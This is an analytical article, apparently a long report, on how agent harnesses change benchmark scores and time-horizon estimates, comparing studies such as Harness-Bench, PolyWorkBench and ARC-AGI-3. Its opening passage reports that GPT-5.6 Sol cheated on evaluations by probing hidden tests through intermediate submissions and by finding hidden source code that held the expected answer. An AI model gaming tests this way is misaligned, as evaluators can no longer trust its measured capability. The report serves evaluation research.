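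Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks and places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The choice of scoring rule therefore determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks typical of its generation or far ahead of every rival.

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that equals about a year and a half of progress. METR's largest gap between harnesses, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a factor of at least 2.7, and its more careful comparisons found no significant difference. Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by only about 38%, so this rule's effect depends heavily on how often the model cheats and on which tasks.

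Cheating on the longest tasks affects the measured horizon most. Leaving out the affected runs removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks, so little data constrained the long end of the fitted curve. Counting the runs as successes pushed the horizon far past the range where METR trusts its suite. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, so the factor of 24 is very uncertain. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which counts against the highest estimate.

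Resubmission can also make cheating easier. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another task, the model found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. MirrorCode prevents some of these exploits by copying the agent's code to a separate environment for scoring and keeping an average of 34% of the tests hidden. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded in the current scaffold.

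### What a deployed agent has

A deployed coding agent has several of the aids used in these experiments. It can compact its context, run tests and continue for as long as the customer's budget and the vendor's limits allow. Large token budgets can be inexpensive compared with skilled work. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

A customer may still have good reason to stop earlier than an evaluator would. Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $2 run succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40. If a $10 run succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. Spending $20 to reach 32% raises the cost to about $63, even though the agent looks more capable. (The figures are invented, but AISI and Irregular found the same fall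 and rise on their difficult tasks.)

Deployed agents have no oracle to tell them whether an answer is correct. A test suite is the closest substitute, but it checks only what its author thought to test, so an agent can pass every visible test and still fail a hidden one. A user's report that the program still gives the wrong total may help more than a bare "incorrect" because it describes the fault. But the user has to notice the fault first, and each report takes time that an unattended evaluation does not count. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic for work that a program can verify, such as code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

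Parallel attempts have a similar limitation. A customer can start ten agents on the same repair, but the benefit depends on a person or an automated check identifying the right result. The customer also uses the agent's final version, so a correct answer that the agent later overwrote is useless to them. An answer that passes the tests without fixing the problem is useless too.

AISI's prompt to think again would be the easiest part of its protocol to transfer. Any production harness could send it after the agent's first attempt, because it requires no answer key. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 12.7 points with this prompt and no feedback, and models that found a correct answer kept it. Customers may gain less than that, because every run in the study allowed further answers, and the models might have taken more care if they had had only one.

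## Benchmarks that run the same model in several harnesses

METR has compared only a few models in two commercial products, all on its own tasks. Several public benchmarks cover many more models and kinds of work in different harnesses, and their results range from gaps of nearly 50 percentage points to no gain. The largest gaps mostly involve a harness that works badly in general or with a particular model. Among harnesses that work reasonably well, the differences are usually a few percentage points, although some Claude models may gain more from Claude Code.

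### Large gaps

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that records accuracy and cost, runs many of its models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repair, and 34% in HAL's own generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the generalist harness, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored nearly 48 points lower in the generalist harness. If a drop from 68% to 34% applied at every task length, it would cut a time horizon to about a sixth on GPT-5's curve. METR would almost certainly have noticed an effect that large.

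Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed HAL's data on 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialist harness matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of progress. However, they compared the lowest cost of reaching a given accuracy in each harness, so the two results may come from different models.

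The models' rankings also changed substantially on most of HAL's benchmarks, though they stayed much the same on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, replacing the generalist harness with Open Deep Research made some models cheaper to run and more accurate but made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialist harness consistently made the models cheaper and more accurate.

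Most of these comparisons use HAL's generalist harness as the baseline. In this harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the internet. A model that handles this format badly would probably score higher in almost any other harness. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline, and that the specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. HAL's results therefore show how much a poor harness can lower a model's score, but they are much weaker evidence of the difference between two good harnesses.

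The gap is smaller when the baseline is a harness built for software work. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard compiled by the company Morph, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard scaffold for that benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. A gain of that size would make the time horizon about 1.9 times as long on Opus 4.5's curve. METR found no gain from Claude Code for the same model, but its comparison was too imprecise to rule out one this large.

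*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on office work. Its 67 tasks mix several languages (one involves turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet), and a program scores each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses.

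Each of these scores is the average from the best of up to three complete runs of the benchmark. When Li and colleagues instead took the best of three results for each task, the gap between Opus 4.8's scores in the two products shrank from 0.225 to 0.141. So in Codex, the model could do some of the tasks it failed in its best run, but not reliably.

Opus 4.8 may also have failed to deliver usable work more often in Codex. A language model separately scored the quality of the finished files, and Opus 4.8 scored above zero on 66 of the 67 tasks in Claude Code but on only 51 in Codex. Its average scores on those tasks were similar, at 0.83 in Claude Code and 0.79 in Codex. Much of the gap may therefore come from a minority of tasks that went completely wrong.

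### Small gaps and losses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested ten models in seven harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and context management. The 274 general tasks include repairing software, working with business records and doing research. A program checks three to seven parts of each result and gives credit for each correct part. An agent that cleans a sales file correctly but leaves its report incomplete might score 0.79. A prohibited action, such as disclosing sensitive data, reduces the score to zero.

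For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The tenth, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. No harness was best for every model. Claude Code, for instance, had the highest score for GPT-5.6 Luna and the lowest for Kimi K3.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that more elaborate harnesses did no better than a minimal one. The study gave agents chains of 20 coding requests taken from the histories of real projects. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code it had left after the previous request. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. The study ran its main experiment in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness, and then repeated 58 of the 280 chains in three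 other harnesses.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex | OpenHands | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

The table gives the number of chains completed out of 58. Models did better in mini-swe-agent in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. In five of those eleven, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The largest difference is 29.3 percentage points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex.

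The twelve comparisons are not independent, because each model's three comparisons share a single mini-swe-agent attempt. If that attempt was lucky, all three alternatives would look worse. This probably explains little of the result, because on the full set of 280 chains, each model's first attempt came within about a point of its average over eight attempts. The first attempt could still have been luckier on the smaller set than on the full one.

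Changing the harness also had little effect on which chains failed. Between 67% and 90% of chains had the same outcome in mini-swe-agent and the alternative. When a model failed a chain in both, it made its first mistake at the same request about half the time. Cuadron and Gupta attribute most failures to mistakes the agent never notices, and none of the three harnesses enabled the models to check their work reliably.

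### Why the studies disagree

**Weak harnesses.** One poor harness can create a large gap even if the others are equally good. In Harness-Bench, Nanobot had the lowest score for six of the ten models, which seems to be partly due to a fault in its context management. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that in 38 of them, Nanobot replaced a tool's result with a compaction notice before the model had seen it. During one software repair, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and did not start writing the fix until its 46th model request.

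Excluding Nanobot narrows the gaps between the best and worst harnesses for the three GPT-5.6 models from 5.0–6.6 points to 2.6–3.3 points. HAL's generalist harness may similarly widen the gaps on the HAL leaderboard. The difference between the best and worst harness is therefore of little use on its own for understanding the choice most users face, because they would avoid a harness that works badly with their model.

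Harness-Bench ran each combination of task, model and harness only once, so some of the remaining differences are due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.6 points lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, with a published 95% interval of 3.0 to 10.2. This implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference, or about 1.3 for each harness. As a rough estimate, if six harnesses were equally good, errors of this size would still put about 3.3 points between the highest and lowest scores on average. With Nanobot excluded, the gaps for the GPT-5.6 models are no larger than this.

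Kimi K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode, a gap too large to explain this way. Repeated runs would show which of the smaller differences are real. PolyWorkBench repeated its runs but reported the best one, which favours combinations with erratic results. Some of its figures differ between tables by up to 0.024, more than GLM-5.1's whole range across harnesses.

**Tool incompatibility.** Qwen's result in Goose has a more specific cause. Goose gives the model a command line and a tool for opening images, but no separate tool for reading text files. Across 261 inspected runs, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file. It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a tool for reading text files. Other models in Goose read the files through the command line.

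This explains at most about a third of the gap. The 69 requests came from only 33 tasks, and even if the right tool had earned Qwen full marks on all of them, its average would have risen by about 13 points. On other tasks, Qwen read the files and worked out what to do, but never wrote the plan or carried it out. Its typical run in Goose made 5 model requests, compared with 15 in OpenCode. Goose may have let the model stop too soon, or Qwen may have handled Goose's instructions badly.

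**Unequal budgets.** A harness can also do better because it spends more. Harness-Bench limited every harness to 150 turns, but a turn costs more in some harnesses than in others. Higher spending did not generally improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much per task in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, yet it fully completed 25% of tasks in Nanobot and 31% in OpenClaw. Of all seven harnesses, OpenClaw had the lowest average cost and, by a very small margin, the highest rate of full completion.

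Time limits can matter more than spending limits. PolyWorkBench stopped every run after 30 minutes, so a slow harness could fail tasks it would have finished with more time. A customer who leaves an agent running overnight would not face that limit.

Most of these benchmarks also use short runs, so they reveal little about how harnesses affect long ones. In Harness-Bench, the average run produced about 22,000 tokens of new text, far below the 200,000 at which the harnesses had to start managing their context. Claude Opus 5.5 needed a median of 216 model calls for a chain of 20 coding requests, or about 11 per request, and each request began with an empty record. Subagents and compaction can add little to work of this length, so the small gaps between harnesses may not carry over to much longer tasks.

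*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) has tasks better suited to testing this. It contains 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model or a set of slides for a client. Bankers took 5 hours per task on average and up to 21 hours, and agents made as many as 539 model calls on one task. The software that runs the benchmark keeps the harness separate from the model, so an evaluator can change either one. The human completion times would also make it easier to relate a harness comparison to a time horizon. Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, failed nearly half of the scoring criteria, and bankers considered none of its results ready for a client.

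### Models trained for their maker's harness

Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of HAL's benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that training Claude inside Claude Code, while adjusting the product to suit the model, could give the pair an advantage that outsiders cannot easily copy, because only Anthropic can change both. They say their data cannot show that this kind of training caused the result.

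If the advantage comes from the pairing, Claude Code should help Claude models more than it helps other companies' models. PolyWorkBench's scores can be used to test this.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Average of five other models | 0.806 | 0.783 | 0.768 | 0.760 |

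The two Claude models scored about 0.2 higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while the five models from companies that make neither product scored only about 0.02 higher, so the pairing of model and harness matters. Opus 4.7 did as well in Hermes, which in this benchmark gave the model only a command line, as it did in Claude Code. This suggests that its lower score in Codex comes from a problem with Codex rather than a special benefit from Claude Code. Opus 4.8 appears to benefit from Claude Code, since it scored 0.118 higher there than in Hermes.

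In the chained coding study, which did not test Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 also had its lowest score in Codex. That makes three Claude models that did worst in Codex, on two quite different kinds of work. Using Codex as the common harness would probably make Claude models look weaker than they are.

OpenAI's models show no similar advantage in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.5 had its second-lowest PolyWorkBench score in Codex. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, Codex ranked sixth of seven for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and fifth for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the chained coding study, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 28 chains in Codex and 32 in mini-swe-agent. METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex was also low.

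The exception is a separate set of 26 Harness-Bench tasks that involve images or other media. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra scored best in Codex, and Luna had its second-best score there. Kimi K3 and the open model Gemma-4-31B had their worst scores in Codex. Codex may handle images in a way that suits OpenAI's models better than others. With so few tasks and only one run of each, the pattern could easily change if the tests were repeated.

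None of these results separates the effect of training a model in a harness from the effect of designing the harness around the model. Anthropic's engineers could have written Claude Code's prompts and tool descriptions to suit Claude's habits without training the model in the product. A cleaner test would run GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for Codex, in both Codex and a plain harness. If training for the product matters, GPT-5-Codex should gain more from Codex than GPT-5 does. Anthropic and OpenAI could go further and compare a model before and after it trains in the product, but outsiders usually have access only to the finished model.

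### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

A more capable model might recover from a missing tool or a confusing prompt, as most models in Goose did. If so, the harness should matter less as models improve. Harness-Bench gives some support for this. Yao and colleagues calculated each model's average score and how much its scores varied across the seven harnesses. Models with higher averages varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.76. (A value of −1 would mean that the order by average score was exactly the reverse of the order by variation.)

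The correlation depends partly on how Yao and colleagues measured strength. A model that fails badly in one harness has a lower average and more variation across harnesses, so the two are correlated even if weak models are no more sensitive in general. The clearest case is Qwen, whose average over all seven harnesses was 52.8, the lowest of any model. Without Goose and Nanobot, its average was 61.8, higher than Gemma's in the same five harnesses. Ranking the models by their score in their best harness weakens the correlation to about −0.54. Leaving out Qwen and Gemma, the two weakest models, gives about −0.52 for the other eight. Neither figure is strong evidence with so few models.

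The pattern also disappears for full completion, which requires every part of a task to be right. On this measure, the correlation between a model's average score and its variation between harnesses was only +0.16. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and varied little between harnesses, but it fully completed 23% of tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes. GLM-5.3's full completion rate ranged from 22% in Codex to 36% in OpenCode.

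One likely reason is that a run with a small omission still earns part of the score but gets no credit for completion. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from several people. In Hermes, it overlooked a valid declaration that one person had already sent, recorded it as missing and asked for it again. Its later checks confirmed that the files it had saved were intact, but they could not catch this error because it had never saved the declaration. In Goose, the same model saved the declaration and sent that person no reminder. Strong models make fewer mistakes like this, but they often come so close to finishing that a single one determines whether they complete the task.

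Full completion is also closer to what a time horizon measures, because METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. But it is noisier than the average score. The published interval for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the completion rates of seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 5 points by chance alone. The gaps for several models are not much larger than that, so there could be a weak relationship between gap size and model strength that the data are too noisy to show.

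Other benchmarks do not show sensitivity to the harness declining steadily as models get stronger, either. Opus 4.8 has both the highest score on PolyWorkBench and the largest gap between harnesses. In the chained coding study, Opus 5.5 was the strongest of the four models, but it lost more chains in Codex than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. Stronger models may be better at working around a broken tool but may still depend on the harness to finish everything a task requires.

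### Disclosing, fixing or choosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that a score for a long agent task should not count as evidence about a model unless the evaluator discloses the harness. To support this, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The simplest harness had no compaction, retries or checks on the agent's work. The second added compaction and retries, and the most elaborate also checked each step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the simplest to the most elaborate harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed them by at most 5 points.

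They summarise this by dividing the average variance across harnesses by the average variance across models, which gives 7.8. This ratio depends heavily on the models, harnesses and tasks compared, as they partly acknowledge by saying it is not universal. They chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately chose harnesses that differed. The same calculation on Harness-Bench's general tasks gives about 1 for the eight strongest models. Adding Gemma, a weaker model, lowers the ratio to about 0.3.

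Zhang and colleagues also found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Many of the differences in score between the models were tiny. In the simplest harness, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by half a percentage point, which is one successful run out of 200.

Evaluators have reason to disclose their harnesses whatever the exact ratio is. If one company reports 55% and a competitor 50%, readers need to know whether both used the same harness before they conclude anything about the models. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, step limits, context management, retry rules, permissions, logs and checks used in an evaluation. Filling one in would take little effort. Because commercial products change often, the card would also need the exact harness version, which Yao and colleagues give for all seven of their harnesses. But even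 readers who know that two harnesses differed cannot work out what the scores would have been in the same one.

Fixing one harness for all models solves that problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI recommends mini-swe-agent for comparing models on SWE-bench Verified. But the choice of harness can change the ranking. Qwen would score 27 points below Gemma on a leaderboard that used only Goose, but 6 points above it on one that used only OpenCode. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running every model in at least two harnesses, the minimum Zhang and colleagues recommend, and checking whether the order changes.

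To predict how a model will perform in a product, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing it in the harness that the product will use. To estimate the most a model can do, they recommend trying several harnesses and taking the best result.

With errors of the size estimated above, luck alone would put the highest of seven equally good harnesses about 1.7 points above their average. To avoid this bias, Yao and colleagues chose harnesses using one set of tasks and measured the benefit on another. Choosing a harness separately for each model, instead of one good harness for all of them, raised the rate of full completion by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed average scores by less than 0.2. Using one good harness for all models may therefore lower scores only a little on average, although a model that fits it as badly as Qwen fitted Goose would still score much lower.

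An evaluator could go further and count a task as solved if the agent completes it in any harness, but few users can get that level of performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully completed 49 of Harness-Bench's general tasks in both Codex and OpenCode, 25 only in Codex and 31 only in OpenCode. Counting success in either would raise its completion rate by 9 percentage points over OpenCode alone. Some of that gain comes from having two attempts, and a customer would still need a way to tell which result was right.

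## Experiments that change one part of the harness

Swapping a whole harness changes its prompts, tools and context management together, so the result rarely shows which part made the difference. Experiments that change only one or two parts are more informative. In the most striking result, from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% in another whose context management preserved more of the model's earlier work. Changes to tools and subagents have had more varied effects on coding benchmarks, and some of those gains may come from using more tokens.

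### The same puzzle games in two harnesses

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The agent gets no instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to explore each game turn by turn, infer the goal and the rules, and plan its moves. The games require no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the agent took with the median for people who completed it. An agent gets no bonus for beating the median, and later levels carry more weight, according to The Decoder. Astra's score of 62.7% is therefore not the percentage of games it solved.

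ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own context-management features. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The games come from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish.

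| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

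At the same reasoning effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 points at the highest setting to 80 at the low setting. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be noise, but the gaps between the harnesses are too large and consistent to be noise.

### What the Standard harness discards

OpenAI had already studied the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the July version of the official harness lost information. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation.

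Suppose a door in one game stays open only while a block rests on a switch. After some experimenting, the model works this out and plans to push the block three squares left. It makes the first push. If the harness then discards its reasoning, the model sees on the next turn that it pushed a block, but may not know why. Unless it wrote the rule in its notes, it has to infer the rule again, perhaps by wasting moves on the switch. With its reasoning preserved, it can simply make the second push. (The game is invented.)

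OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with its reasoning retained and with compaction in place of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that the model reasoned less before each move, because it could build on what it had already worked out about the game, and that it followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

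OpenAI gave one score for the two changes together, so its experiment cannot show how much each contributed. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra still gained 61.5 points from the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, there was none to preserve, so the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the harness keeps the conversation. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to none than with it set to low, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in visible text, which it can then keep in its notes. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

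Astra still had its notes as a memory under the Standard harness. It wrote them in a dense shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. The harness therefore partly tests how well a model chooses what to write down. ARC Prize considers this a fair demand on a general intelligence and keeps the Standard harness for comparing different companies' models. It uses the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with its developer's own features.

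A larger token budget cannot explain the Provider Adapter's advantage. ARC Prize did not hold total tokens equal, but Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved in both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy, so the cap evidently did not cut the Standard runs short.

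The model still mattered a great deal. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private set, about 55 points below Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but 37 points of that gap came from changing the harness.

### Why these scores cannot give a time horizon

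ARC Prize's comparison is strong evidence that context handling affects performance, because the model and the games stayed the same and the effect appeared at every level of effort. OpenAI found an effect in the same direction with a different model. But neither result shows how much Astra's time horizon would increase with better context handling.

ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly one every ten minutes. The human baseline counts actions instead of minutes. Games this short cannot show how quickly success falls as tasks take people longer, however many actions the agent needs.

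The score is also not a success rate, so METR's curve does not apply to it. Treating the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% as a rise in success rate would multiply GPT-5's horizon by an absurd factor of about 2,500. Using Astra's 98.6% at max effort instead of its 99.9% at high effort would reduce that factor to about 100, so a 1.3-point difference between two single runs would change the result 25-fold.

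Forgetting probably also hurts performance more in these games than in software work. A coding agent that loses its reasoning can reread the code, look at its changes and run the tests again, but an agent in one of these games has to work out a lost rule again from its record or by taking more actions, which lower its score.

METR's harness swaps support this view. OpenAI says that Codex uses both retained reasoning and compaction. If those settings helped as much on METR's tasks, GPT-5's measured horizon should have been much longer in Codex than in Triframe, but it was somewhat shorter. This evidence is only indirect, because METR ran Codex in a wrapper and OpenAI may have changed the product since. METR's own scaffolds may also have preserved enough of the model's reasoning to make the difference small.

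Evaluators of long tasks should still check what their scaffolds discard. OpenAI says it traced surprisingly low scores on ARC-AGI-3, and on at least one earlier public benchmark, to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages. Such a fault could shorten a measured time horizon without leaving an obvious error in the results.

### Memory, code and extra agents in the games

Other harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 add more than context management. In one called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against the game. Astra had already scored at least 96.7% on these games in the Provider Adapter, which leaves almost no room to measure how much the code tool helps.

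Claude Opus 5 had more room to improve, with an official score of about 30%. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia let it clear every level. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% with the same model. Strands compares its own run with ARC Prize's official score, so the harness may not be the only difference. Both results come from complete harnesses, so they cannot show which part produced the gain.

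Adding memory and tools does not guarantee a good result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a version of OpenClaw with memory and code execution that scored 5.2% on the public games in May. DreamTeam, which coordinates six agents with fixed roles through shared files, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. The entries may use different models, so their scores cannot be used to rank the components.

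In one experiment, a model used another model's written memory. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. A second agent, running the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash, learned from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written and scored 96.42. Useful notes can therefore carry over to a model from another company. But the manuals covered the same games the second agent played, so it had much less to discover. Measuring the manuals' benefit would require running Gemini 3.7 Flash without them, and new games would be needed to test whether their lessons apply more widely.

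Removing one component at a time may not fully isolate its effect. In sethkarten's *Continual Harness*, the model chooses at each step whether to act in the game, update its memory, edit or run a saved skill, or edit or run a subagent. Without the memory, the model might save the same information as a skill or rely more on subagents. The loss in score would then understate how useful the memory was. Adding each component to a bare loop, as well as removing it from the full harness, would help reveal such substitutes.

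### Tools, prompts and subagents on coding benchmarks

The cleanest coding result that Zhang and colleagues collect is for WarpGrep, a subagent that searches a codebase for the main agent. Adding it to otherwise identical infrastructure raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the gain applied equally at every task length and success started near 50%, it would lengthen a time horizon by about 11% on GPT-5's curve and 16% on Claude Opus 4.5's. METR's harness comparisons could not have detected an effect this small.

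Tool changes can have much larger effects when the original tools suit the model badly. When the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Having fewer tools means fewer tool descriptions in the record and fewer chances to choose the wrong tool. But if the set of tasks was small, the rise could be luck, since one extra success on five tasks would produce it. Zhang and colleagues also cite a roughly tenfold improvement on coding benchmarks from changing the context format and tool definitions. If that refers to success rates, the model must have started at about 10% or below, so the original tools barely worked for it.

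One developer raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, by changing the prompts, verification and middleware (software that acts between the model's steps). Because the developer changed all three, the result does not show how much the prompts contributed. Verification could account for a good part of the gain, since it gives the agent another chance to correct its work. McFadyen and colleagues found that further answers without feedback added 8.4 points on TerminalBench.

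Zhang and colleagues list these gains without token counts. A search subagent uses its own tokens to read files, and verification adds work after the first solution. A fair test would give both versions the same total number of tokens, including those used by subagents. The gain from WarpGrep might shrink in that test, or it might grow if the subagent saves the main agent more tokens than it uses.

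### Automated harness optimisation

A program can also search for a better harness by running an agent on a set of tasks, changing the harness's prompts or code, and keeping the changes that raise the score. On Terminal-Bench 2, one such program, AHE, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Another, Meta-Harness, reached 76.4% with a fixed model.

AHE's gain of 7.3 points would multiply a horizon by about 1.6 on GPT-5's curve and 1.9 on Opus 4.5's, again assuming that it applied at every task length. Part of such a gain may be luck, because the best of 20 equally good harnesses would score about 3.7 points above their average if each score had an independent standard error of 2 points. The optimiser may also add instructions that help only on the benchmark's tasks.

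Zhang and colleagues say that AHE's harnesses transfer between model families, which suggests that at least some of the changes correct weaknesses that several models share. However, a new model tested on the same benchmark faces the tasks the optimiser used to tune the harness, so success there does not show that the harness will work on unseen tasks.

When Yao and colleagues chose an existing harness for each model and tested those choices on separate tasks, full completion rose by only 2.5 to 2.7 points. The reliable gain from optimising an already good harness may be similarly small.

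ARC-AGI-3 shows the danger of building knowledge of the test into the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-designed harness, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because their scores would partly measure the designers' intelligence. The Provider Adapter instead uses general features that developers can also use for other work. Its success on games that ARC Prize had not published is better evidence that its benefit extends to unseen tasks, at least within this type of game.

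Zhang and colleagues argue that a harness's assumptions can become outdated faster than models improve. For example, a reminder that prevents one model from making a common mistake may only waste tokens with a newer model that no longer makes it. Evaluators who optimise a harness for one model would therefore need to recheck it with each new model release.

### Tasks that outgrow one context window

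Context management should matter more as tasks get longer, because a harness has to discard nothing while the whole record still fits. Once it starts compacting the record, an agent can lose the same fact at any later compaction. Take the theatre's booking repair, where each turn added 2,000 tokens and the harness cut the record from 100,000 tokens to 20,000. It would compact the record 9 times in 400 turns and 49 times in 2,000. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping an important fact, the fact would survive the shorter run about 63% of the time and the longer one only 8% of the time. (The 95% is invented, and a good summary may protect the most important facts much better.)

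A memory file could prevent much of this loss, because its notes stay unchanged when the harness compacts the conversation. The agent still has to recognise that a fact is worth saving and reread the file at the right moment. On this reasoning, persistent memory should help little on a task that fits in one context window and much more on one that requires dozens of compactions. None of the experiments described here measured how the benefit changes with task length.

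Better tools should help differently, by lowering the risk of a fatal mistake at each step. If that risk is 1%, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the risk lets it complete about 138 steps with the same chance of success. In this simple model, a tool that halves the risk doubles the horizon, whether it starts at ten minutes or ten hours.

Subagents probably fall between the two. Their brief reports should become more useful as a task requires more reading, but each report can omit something important, just as a compaction summary can. Verification may matter more than either on long jobs, because an error the agent misses early can spoil everything it builds afterwards. This too is inference, but it fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that mistakes the agent never noticed caused most of the failed chains of coding requests.

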